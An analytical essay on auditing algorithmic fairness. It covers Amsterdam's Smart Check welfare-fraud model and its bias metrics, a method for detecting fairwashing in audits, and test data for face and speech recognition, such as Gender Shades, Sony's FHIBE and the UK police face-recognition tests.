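When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and passes it to investigators if something looks wrong. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the applicant's home. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports, citing a city official, that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model to take over the caseworker's first screening, send fewer people to the investigators and select them more accurately. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

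Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature added to a score. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. The model flagged every application with a score above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee first checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

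The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, whose labels were doubtful. If caseworkers had more often wrongly marked non-Dutch people as worth investigating, the model would learn to do the same. The city also admitted that staff could interpret the label "investigation-worthy" differently. Because the data covered only people already chosen for investigation, more than half of the cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports.

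### A trial without consequences

Testing the model on held-out investigations would have repeated all these problems, so the city ran it on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022 and asked experts to re-examine the ones it flagged. The experts' findings had no effect on the applicants, so nobody lost benefits because of an untested model. The trial gave the city new labels, including for people whom caseworkers had let through.

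However, the experts re-examined only flagged applications, so for the rest the city had to rely on the caseworkers' original view that nothing needed investigating. The city could calculate the false discovery rate and the false positive share from the experts' new labels and a count of applicants. The false positive rate also depends on the number of unflagged people who had done nothing wrong, which the city had to take from the caseworkers' judgements. If caseworkers had missed many faulty applications, the city would have counted those applicants as innocent, and the false positive rate would have come out too low.

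Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model. The last two rows follow from the others.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Base rate (implied) | 47% | 60% | |
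| True positive rate (implied) | 44% | 59% | |

Dividing a group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share of the group that was not worth investigating. This is 13.70/25.86, or 53%, for Dutch applicants and 17.68/43.88, or 40%, for non-Dutch applicants. The base rates, the shares worth investigating, are therefore 47% and 60%. The true positive rate is the share of the group flagged correctly divided by the base rate. For Dutch applicants, the share flagged correctly is 34.58% − 13.70% = 20.88%.

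Whether the model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on the fairness criterion. It did not flag 65% of Dutch and 47% of non-Dutch applicants, an impact ratio of 0.72, so it fails demographic parity and the four-fifths rule. Among applicants who should not have been flagged, those who were non-Dutch were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as those who were Dutch. However, a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. A city that wanted to defend the model could have published only this measure, the false discovery rate, and argued that the model was, if anything, biased against Dutch people.

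### Why the city chose the false positive share

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of each whole group that is wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden all groups equally. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city's guide for its developers, also gives a practical reason to use the false positive share, which can be calculated without labels for the people the model did not flag. Officials rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it mainly measured how efficient the predictions were.

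When base rates differ, meeting this criterion can still leave innocent people in one group more likely to be flagged. If the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to the Dutch figure of 13.70%, then with the base rates above, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant. The false positive rate would have been a better measure of the burden on innocent applicants if the city had trusted its labels for unflagged applications.

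### Reweighting the training data

In the first trial, people without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city tried to correct only the nationality gaps, using reweighting, which makes some training cases count more than others.

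Suppose that the training data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, of whom 40 have the label "investigation-worthy", and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 have it. A common version of the method counts each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83. It swaps these weights for people without the label, so that each group has 50 people with the label and 50 without. Nationality is not an input to the model, but some of the inputs are features that are more common in one group than the other. Reweighting makes the model less likely to treat such a feature as a warning sign merely because it is more common in the group that has the label more often.

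In testing, this made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, and by the city's internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. This is to be expected from the figures above, since flags on non-Dutch applicants were already right more often. If the city reduces wrongful flags in that group by keeping only the surest ones, the remaining flags will be right even more often. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also widened, and men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

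Theorems show that a model cannot fully satisfy certain fairness criteria at once when base rates differ, but a more accurate model can come closer to all of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed and argues that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. A perfect version of Smart Check would have flagged 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants, a gap of 13 percentage points instead of 18, with no wrongful flags in either group. The city faced a trade-off because reweighting changed which applicants the model flagged without giving it better information.

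Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such gaps would be hard to detect. A council of welfare recipients and their representatives had already opposed the project. They persuaded the city to drop several features, including age, but in March 2022 they asked the city to end the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

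### The live pilot

The city then used the reweighted model on incoming applications. Lighthouse Reports says this pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the City of Amsterdam says it started in April. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The gaps reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The City of Amsterdam, however, says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The pilot can't settle this disagreement. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully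 replaced the caseworkers' screening, so any comparison had to use caseworkers' results from an earlier period. The city could have compared the two directly if it had randomly assigned incoming applications to the model or to caseworkers.

In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot, and the city council later agreed. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

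### Possible reasons for the reversal

Overcorrection from the reweighting could explain the reversal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. For men and women, something else must have changed between the tests and the pilot, because the city had not reweighted by sex and the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often in testing.

One possible explanation is a change in the applicants. The model had been trained on people under suspicion, but in the pilot it screened everyone, which probably explains why it flagged so many people. If 7% of applicants deserve an investigation and the original model's error rates for Dutch applicants still hold, then of every 1,000 applicants the model would rightly flag 31 of the 70 who deserve one and wrongly flag 240 of the 930 who do not. It would send investigators 271 people, almost four times as many as caseworkers do, and nearly nine in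 ten of them would not deserve an investigation. These numbers are only illustrative, since the city had changed the model by then and nobody knows what share of applicants deserve an investigation.

But lower base rates alone would not have turned the gap against Dutch applicants. If the reweighted model wrongly flagged 13.70% of each group in testing, its false positive rates were about 26% for Dutch and 34% for non-Dutch applicants. When almost everyone in both groups is innocent, the share of each group wrongly flagged is nearly the same as its false positive rate, so non-Dutch applicants should again have been wrongly flagged more often. Either the new applicants also differed in other ways, such as their assets or housing, or the gap had another cause.

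The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for a population in which few people deserve an investigation. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but not necessarily the gap between groups. The city could easily check the effect on the gap. Anyone with a score above 0.7, for example, already has a flag and a label, so staff could recompute the gaps as if the threshold had been 0.7. Outsiders who have only the totals at a single threshold can't do this calculation.

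Chance may also have played a large part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher, the z-statistic would be 1.8, which is not statistically significant. The gap would be significant only if the model wrongly flagged more than about 18% of the men. For the earlier 14% gap against men to be significant, the rate would have to be even higher or the sample larger. The near doubling for non-Western nationalities in the first trial is much harder to attribute to chance, unless the groups were very small.

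The reversal may also have come from the staff who labelled the applications. In both trials, a flag counted as wrong when a member of staff decided that the application did not deserve an investigation. If staff cleared women and Dutch people more readily, those groups would seem to get more wrongful flags even if the model treated all groups equally. This bias could explain the reversal only if it changed between the trials. Staff may have changed how strictly they judged different applicants, because their judgements had no consequences in the first trial but could start a real investigation in the pilot.

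The results don't separate a change in the applicants from a change in the reviewers' standards, or either from chance. Running the original model on the pilot applications would help only partly, because it would flag some people who were never checked because the reweighted model had not flagged them. The city would have needed a random sample of all applications, flagged or not, each judged by two reviewers who did not know the model's score. The reviewers' disagreements would have shown how subjective the label was, and the unflagged cases how many faulty applications the model missed.

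Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, and there was a good statistical case for it. With 800 men and 800 women, and wrongful flags for about 15% of each, the 95% interval for the gap between the two rates extends 3.5 percentage points either way, so even a measured gap of zero would not have ruled out a true gap of three points. If 1,600 applications arrive in three months, a year's worth would halve that margin. But the city wanted to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, which no amount of testing could do. Agreeing in advance on the largest acceptable gap would have been more useful. The city's handbook tells developers to set such a threshold with the people concerned, though it notes that there is no widely accepted way to choose one.

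### The comparison with caseworkers

Before the pilot, the city had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to investigate women needlessly than men, and Dutch people than non-Dutch people, which was the opposite of the original model's pattern. In the pilot, the reweighted model's errors had the same pattern as the caseworkers'.

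According to the city's register entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That was the result of the comparison before the pilot, and the pilot did not support it. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim.

Ratios can also make such a comparison misleading. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people, so they could not have wrongly flagged more than that. If they wrongly flagged 4% of one group and 3% of another, the ratio would be about the same as the original model's 17.68% to 13.70%. But the caseworkers' gap would be one person in 100, while the model's was about four in 100. The handbook recommends the false discovery rate for comparing a model with human decision-makers, because it requires information only about the people each flagged. Even that comparison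 is fair only if both screen similar applicants, since flags are right more often when more of the applicants should be flagged.

When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that this was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times, according to Pulitzer Center. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council of welfare recipients, replied that the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory too. Her point is fair, because the city would still have to justify the cost and risks of a model that is no worse than its caseworkers. By Lighthouse Reports' figures, Smart Check found hardly any more cases worth investigating.

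### Code that the city ran

The journalists asked Amsterdam for its code and documents in January 2023 and were surprised to get them immediately. Having the model let them invent an applicant and see how each detail changed the score. To test the model on real applicants, they depended on city officials, who ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports believes this was the first arrangement of its kind.

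The arrangement revealed that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city later confirmed that its own bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Outside auditors can choose their own questions under such an arrangement, but not if they only read the audited party's report.

But the journalists could not confirm that officials had run the code unchanged, on complete records and with the right version of the model, or that staff had labelled the cases carefully. Some totals for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were much the same.

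An auditor can at least check that such totals are consistent. The false positive share must equal the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, and for Dutch applicants 34.58% × 39.60% gives 13.7%. If everyone's sex and nationality is recorded, the wrongful flags for men and women must also add up to the same number as those for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. These checks catch mistakes and mixed-up files, but not carefully invented numbers.

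### Checking against a second source

Stronger assurance requires a source that the audited party does not control. The journalists compared the city's totals with its internal reports and found that they largely agreed, but both came from the city. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, propose a more formal check for cases where a company sets up a special interface for auditors, which may not behave like the system the public uses. The auditor works in four steps:

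1. Collect answers from the auditors' interface and compute the fairness measure.
2. Collect some answers from an independent source, such as the website that ordinary users see.
3. Match the two sets and count the mismatches.
4. Raise an alarm if there are more mismatches than honest differences between the sources would produce.

The sources rarely match perfectly. For example, the auditors' interface may have a field for sex, while the public website only has names, from which the auditor must guess. If the matching is right 94.2% of the time, an honest company will produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, and more than 12 would be suspicious. If the company's answers to the auditor differ from its real decisions in a share γ of cases, and the matching is right with probability p, the expected share of mismatches is

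γ × p + (1 − γ) × (1 − p).

With γ at 32%, this is 34%, or about 43 mismatches in 127 comparisons. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report a 70% chance of detection in this situation, from a simulation based on census data with 750 queries in total. By their own formula, detection should be nearly certain, so the 70% figure is doubtful, but the principle is sound. They also prove that the auditor must estimate the accuracy of the matching from outside sources. If the company could supply this estimate, it could pass off any number of mismatches as noise.

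In Amsterdam, applicants could have been the second source. Volunteers could have asked the city for their records and given them to the journalists, who had the model and could have checked whether its scores matched the city's decisions. Because volunteers are not a random sample, the journalists would have learned little about the size of any gap, but they would have found out whether the city had used the same model.

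### When the model changes after the audit

Smart Check passed its bias test in one version and on one set of applicants, so the result may not hold for other versions or applicants. A regulator who approves a model has the same problem, because companies often update their models after an audit, and a full audit can take months. One strict solution is to require the new version to give the same answers as the old one on the cases the auditor tested. But if there are enough test cases to determine the model's behaviour, this forbids almost any real change.

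Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, look for a looser condition. The owner tells the auditor which models it might switch to, and the auditor uses a sample of the current model's decisions to estimate its gap in selection rates. The auditor then searches the list for models with the same gap. In a "weak" audit, the auditor has to find only one such model, while a "strong" audit requires finding all of them and admitting no others, so that the owner can switch freely among them without a new audit. They prove that both are possible with a limited sample when the list is finite, but for some infinite families of very flexible models, no sample is large enough.

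The guarantee preserves whatever gap the audit found, whether or not it was acceptable. It also concerns selection rates, which can be calculated without outcome labels, whereas Amsterdam's criterion depended on its reviewers' judgements. Most importantly for a city in Amsterdam's position, the guarantee assumes that the people stay the same while the model changes. For example, if a model flags everyone without savings, and 30% of both men and women have none, it flags both groups at the same rate. If the share without savings rises to 40% among the women who apply the next year and stays at 30% among the men, the unchanged model will produce a gap of ten percentage points.

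Only new measurements can reveal a gap of that kind. *Applied and Filtered* uses five years of real decisions to examine how disparities at the employment agency changed over time, whereas Amsterdam had a few months of live results. A city that uses such a model regularly would have to re-examine random samples of applications, including some that the model did not flag, for as long as the model runs.

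## Collecting new test data

Amsterdam learned most about Smart Check from cases it collected for testing. Auditors of systems that analyse faces or speech often have to collect new data too, because the systems' logs rarely contain both the correct answer and the person's group. They recruit people, determine which groups they belong to, photograph or record them, and run the system on the photographs or recordings. This costs far more than using an existing test set, but existing test sets have serious weaknesses.

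Many existing test sets have the same gaps as the data the models learned from. For years researchers measured face recognition on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that 77.5% of the people in it were male and 83.5% white. The developers of one system reported 97.35% accuracy on it without a breakdown by race or sex. The creators of many such collections also used face-detection software to find the photographs, so the tests tended to leave out people whose faces the software detects poorly.

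Developers and testers both take pictures from the web, so a model may also have seen the test cases in training. If it has, a high score partly measures memory. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 image collections used in fairness tests. Most came from the internet, and few of the people pictured had consented. The group labels are also a problem, because researchers often guessed people's race and gender from the picture. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), some developers have reacted to the lack of good data by not checking for bias at all.

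### Designing the sample

The auditor first chooses which groups to compare. Legal categories such as race are not always the most useful. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled faces by skin type, which a camera can record, instead of race, because people in one racial category can look very different and the categories vary between countries.

The auditor must next choose whether to sample in proportion to the population or sample each group equally. A proportional sample gives the right overall average but contains few people from small groups. According to census figures in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), 4.0% of people in England and Wales are black, so a proportional sample of 401 people would include about 16 black people. The laboratory's sample of 401 included 111. The overall average of such a sample doesn't describe the public, so the auditor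 has to weight each group's rate by its share of the population. In the laboratory's test of a police search algorithm, the overall false match rate was 2.7%, but weighting the rates for white, Asian and black people by their census shares gives about 0.7%.

If recording conditions differ between groups, the auditor may mistake an effect of lighting for an effect of race. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test in which volunteers walked past street cameras on five days in London and Cardiff. The software correctly recognised 84% of them on the worst day and 93% on the best. More of the black volunteers came on the best day, which partly explains why the software seemed to recognise black people slightly more often than white people. Spreading each group evenly over days and places would have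 avoided this.

As with decision records, it is usually best to ask people about their own ancestry, but annotators are better for things anyone can see in the image, such as head position. Recognisable photographs with ethnic labels are sensitive data, so participants need to know who will receive them, what the tests are for and how to withdraw. They should also get fair pay, although pay can attract people who lie about who they are.

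### How many cases a test needs

To estimate a group's error rate, p, to within a margin d with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

cases from that group. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or about 456. The auditor has to guess p in advance, from a pilot or an earlier test.

| Expected error rate | Margin, in percentage points | Cases per group |
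|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 246 |
| 5% | 2 | 456 |
| 5% | 1 | 1,825 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1,521 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 15,351 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases, and rare errors take especially many cases to measure. Comparing groups takes more still, because both error rates are uncertain. With 456 cases in each of two groups and error rates near 5%, the margin of error for the difference between the rates is 2.8 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 8%, the auditor needs about 1,060 cases per group.

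The number of cases needed multiplies when the auditor examines intersecting groups. Two sexes and three ethnic groups make six combinations, which need 2,736 cases at 456 each. Adding four age bands raises the total to 10,944. Recording disability as yes or no doubles it to 21,888, and people in the rarest combinations are the hardest to recruit.

Taking more photographs of the same people is a poor substitute, because a model that fails on one picture of someone will probably fail on the next. If each person supplies m photographs, and the results for the same person have a correlation of ρ, then n photographs are worth only

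n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With six photographs per person and a correlation of 0.5, 456 photographs of 76 people are worth about 130.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru made this kind of audit widely known with their study of commercial software that labels a face as male or female. They first looked for a suitable test set. IJB-A, a US government collection designed to be geographically diverse, contained 500 people, of whom only 22 (4.4%) were women with darker skin.

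"Gender Shades" used a new test set of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the portraits were free to use. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers merged into "lighter" and "darker" so that small labelling errors would matter less. They inferred the politicians' sex from names, titles and appearance, without asking them.

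In April and May 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the percentage of each group that the software labelled with the wrong sex. The last two columns show the percentage-point gap between the best and worst groups in this test and a follow-up.

| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Gap, 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
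|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 33.8 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 34.4 | 16.7 |

(The paper calls these error rates one minus the positive predictive value, but its numbers are consistent only if they are the misclassified share of each group.)

The disparity was hard to see in the overall error rates, which ranged from 6.3% to 12.1%. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but at least 61% of each product's errors. The test set included about 270 of them, so the 95% confidence interval for IBM's 34.7% error rate on this group extends roughly six points either way. That was precise enough to detect a gap of 34 points, but a sample of this size could easily miss a difference between 5% and 8%.

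The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by testing the South African portraits alone, which had consistent lighting and included both skin types. The products still mislabelled 24% to 36% of darker-skinned women and no more than 6% of any other group. Only 91 of these 437 politicians had lighter skin, but the pattern is too strong for picture quality to be the main cause. The researchers add that skin colour itself may not be the cause either, because it may correlate with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the training data.

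In August 2018 researchers repeated the test. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. The companies had narrowed the gap between groups while also reducing overall error. The researchers also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product mislabelled 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's mislabelled 23%, while neither mislabelled any lighter-skinned men. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the first audit when they announced their updates, so being named may have prompted them to improve. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos cannot confirm this, because nobody had tested those two companies' products in 2017 to show how much they improved without being named.

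In its own version of the test, IBM measured a new error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up found 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. An auditor should therefore decide before the test how to count uncertain answers.

### Sony's FHIBE

Politicians' portraits are of limited use for testing software that detects pedestrians or tracks moving bodies. In November 2025 Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Participants submitted up to ten photographs of themselves, including old ones, in varied clothes and settings. They reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and annotators marked body parts and outlines in each image.

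Sony deliberately left some data out of FHIBE. Alice Xiang, who led the project, explains in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that the team asked for pronouns instead of sex or gender identity, which are more sensitive, and excluded children to protect their privacy and rights. Participants could state whether they had a disability, but Sony publishes only the totals, so outsiders cannot use FHIBE to test for bias against disabled people. The collection also contains relatively few people from rich countries, since 85% of it comes from Africa, Asia and Oceania.

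Sony bought 28,703 images from three data vendors for about $308,500, or $10.75 each, and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. It discarded almost two thirds of the images, many of them for poor quality or faulty consent forms. Each usable image therefore cost about $30, or $74 with the $450,000 included, excluding the time of the 25 staff who worked on the project. The vendors had to pay participants at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep the money, and Sony then tries to replace their images with similar ones.

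Some people submitted photographs of someone else, which makes the "self-reported" labels on those images unreliable. Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images. Its staff then searched the web for 400 randomly chosen people from those remaining and found 14, which suggests that about 3.5% of the remaining people were also doubtful. The removed images disproportionately showed older and lighter-skinned people. Vendors had offered more money for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that this encouraged fraud. If so, the labels are least reliable for the groups that are hardest to recruit.

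#### What the tests on FHIBE found

Xiang and colleagues tested 20 freely available models on eight tasks, including finding people and faces, locating joints, and deciding whether two photographs show the same person. For most tasks they measured the gap between two groups as

D = 1 − (median score of the worst group) / (median score of the best group).

If a model's median score is 0.90 for one group and 0.75 for another, D is 0.17. Because D is based on medians, it does not reflect some serious failures. If a face detector scores 0.90 on 60% of a group's photographs and misses the face completely in the other 40%, the group's median is still 0.90.

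Models tended to do best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. There were many exceptions. Among people of African ancestry with fairly light skin, the face detector RetinaFace did worst on those who use "he", while another detector, MTCNN, did best on those who use "she". The gaps were largest for combinations of attributes. This is partly to be expected, because dividing people into more and smaller groups widens the gap between the best and worst results even by chance.

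The detailed annotations helped the researchers look for causes. RetinaFace did worse on men partly because more of them were bald. A model that divides faces into parts did worse on older people largely because it handled grey and white beards badly. Developers can use such findings to decide what to fix, but the findings don't justify the gap, since bald men and men with grey beards still get worse results.

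Different test sets can also give conflicting results. Person-detection models did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE but on people with lighter skin in FACET, an earlier collection. Xiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in FHIBE to photographs where part of the body is hidden, because they found no significant gap by skin tone among images that showed most of the body. That comparison used fewer images, so it may have missed a smaller gap.

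They also examined two older general-purpose models that link images and text. CLIP chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of people who use "she", as if a man were the default person. BLIP-2 got pronouns wrong five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". The researchers also asked BLIP-2 what crime a person had committed, a question it should reject because it assumes guilt. It gave abusive answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry than for others.

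#### Nine images per group

Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone divides FHIBE into 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. Nine images are too few to measure an error rate. A model that fails on 5% of a group's images would make no mistakes on nine of them 63% of the time, and a model that fails on 28% would still make none one time in twenty. The nine images may also show only one or two people. Xiang and colleagues compared only groups with at least ten people, which excludes many small groups.

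FHIBE therefore works for broad groups and some large intersections, and it can suggest where to look further. Collecting 456 images for every group would require about 563,000 in total and cost about $17 million at $30 each. An auditor who suspects a problem with, say, older women of East African ancestry would do better to recruit several hundred of them.

### Tests of face recognition for the police

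Face-matching software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory found the large racial gaps in the British police search algorithm's false match rates at a threshold of 0.8, but got very different results at other thresholds.

The laboratory used photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, who had consented to such tests. The database it searched contained about 180,000 police custody photographs, divided evenly between men and women and between white, Asian and black people. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, and the table shows how often a search returned a false match.

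| Group | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |

At 0.8, the high false-match rate for black people comes almost entirely from black women, which a breakdown by ethnicity alone would hide. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the false matches but creates a different gap, with the software finding 98% of the Asian people in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the black people. The same software can therefore look fair or unfair if a report covers only one threshold or one kind of error.

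The government published the results on 4 December 2025. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The laboratory's 2026 test covered live face recognition, in which software compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to a match. At a threshold of 55, which police have used, three of the 401 volunteers set off a total of seven false alerts. The false alert rate was 0.54% for black people, 0.10% for Asian people and zero for white people. The laboratory noted that there were too few alerts to reveal a difference, yet called the algorithm equitable at this setting because the difference was not statistically significant.

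That conclusion is too strong. The published averages imply that five of the seven alerts came from one black woman, so the test could neither establish a gap nor rule one out. The gap was plain at lower thresholds, which produced more alerts. At a threshold of 40, the rates were 0.3% for white people, 3.3% for Asian people and 10.2% for black women. The gap is unlikely to have disappeared at 55.

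The false-alert rate may still be small in practice, because the laboratory used a watchlist of 180,000 faces to produce more errors. A watchlist a tenth of that size should produce about a tenth as many false alerts. At a setting of 55, the rate for black women would then be about 1 in 1,200, just within the suggested limit of 1 in 1,000 in police guidance, but this estimate rests on a single person. If a test of n people produces no false alerts, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a group's rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 people, or 300 with a watchlist ten times the normal size, and the laboratory's test included only 60 black women.

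### Tests of speech recognition

Auditors of speech recognition compare the software's transcript with a careful human one and compute the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken.

*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) summarises the best-known test, a 2020 study of five commercial speech-recognition systems by Koenecke and colleagues. The systems had an average word error rate of 35% for black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap persisted when the researchers compared recordings of black and white speakers saying identical phrases. They concluded that the systems had trouble with the sound of black speakers' voices, rather than with their words or grammar.

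Comparing recordings of identical phrases isolates one cause of errors but excludes others that matter to users. Later research linked some errors to the grammar of African American English, such as the use of "be" for a habitual action, and a comparison of identical phrases cannot measure the effect of grammar. To learn how well a system serves people, an auditor also needs recordings of them speaking freely.

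Newer systems make far fewer errors, but the gap remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested nine models on Fair-Speech, a collection of phone recordings of people responding to set prompts. Black speakers had the highest word error rate in all nine. For an older model, Wav2Vec2, their rate was 41.6%, compared with 32.2% for all speakers together. For the most accurate model, a version of Qwen3, the rates were 8.5% and 4.7%. The difference has shrunk from about nine percentage points to four, but the error rate for black speakers has risen from 1.3 to 1.8 times the average. An auditor's conclusion about progress on fairness therefore depends on whether they compare differences or ratios.

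Ordinary conversation is much harder for speech recognition systems. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), five systems had word error rates of 28% to 56% on conversational African American English. Two of them had scored between 16% and 23% on their own benchmark. This comparison can't separate the effect of dialect from that of informal speech, because it has no matching conversations between white speakers. The systems were also small or fairly old. In *Decoding disparities*, the best of four systems had an average word error rate of 59% on recordings of nurses with patients at home, partly because it attributed short replies to the wrong speaker. Tests with clear recordings and set prompts can therefore make systems seem much more accurate than they are in real use.

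### Objections to collecting new data

One objection is that volunteers differ from the people a system will be used on. The politicians in *Gender Shades* posed for official portraits. FHIBE's participants had to pass a short English test and own a reasonably good camera, and many models did better on their photographs than on pictures from the web. The police search test used mostly clear photographs, whereas officers often search with images from security cameras. Such samples probably understate error rates and may also understate gaps between groups, since poor lighting can lose more detail in darker faces. It helps to record people where the system operates, as the National Physical Laboratory did when it sent volunteers through real crowds.

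The police tests of 2025 and 2026 used recordings from 2022. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* notes that a 2023 evaluation of an algorithm from the company NEC used the same recordings. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that NEC's algorithm also produced more false matches for black people at low thresholds. Reusing the recordings makes the algorithms easier to compare, but any peculiarity of the 401 people recorded affects every result, so agreement between the three tests is weaker evidence than agreement between tests on three separate samples would be.

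Once a test set is public, developers can also adjust their models to score well on it. Sony forbids training on FHIBE, except to build tools that reduce bias. But a developer who has used it that way needs other data to test whether the correction works on new people. An auditor can keep part of a test set secret or replace some of it every year, although outsiders can't check results on secret data.

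The most serious objection is that collection burdens the groups it is meant to protect. A sample of 456 people per group would include 9% of a community of 5,000 but less than 0.05% of a group of a million. Members of the small community therefore take on more of the privacy risk, and the result may be a surveillance system that recognises them more reliably. Companies may also collect data without consent. After *Gender Shades*, IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this.

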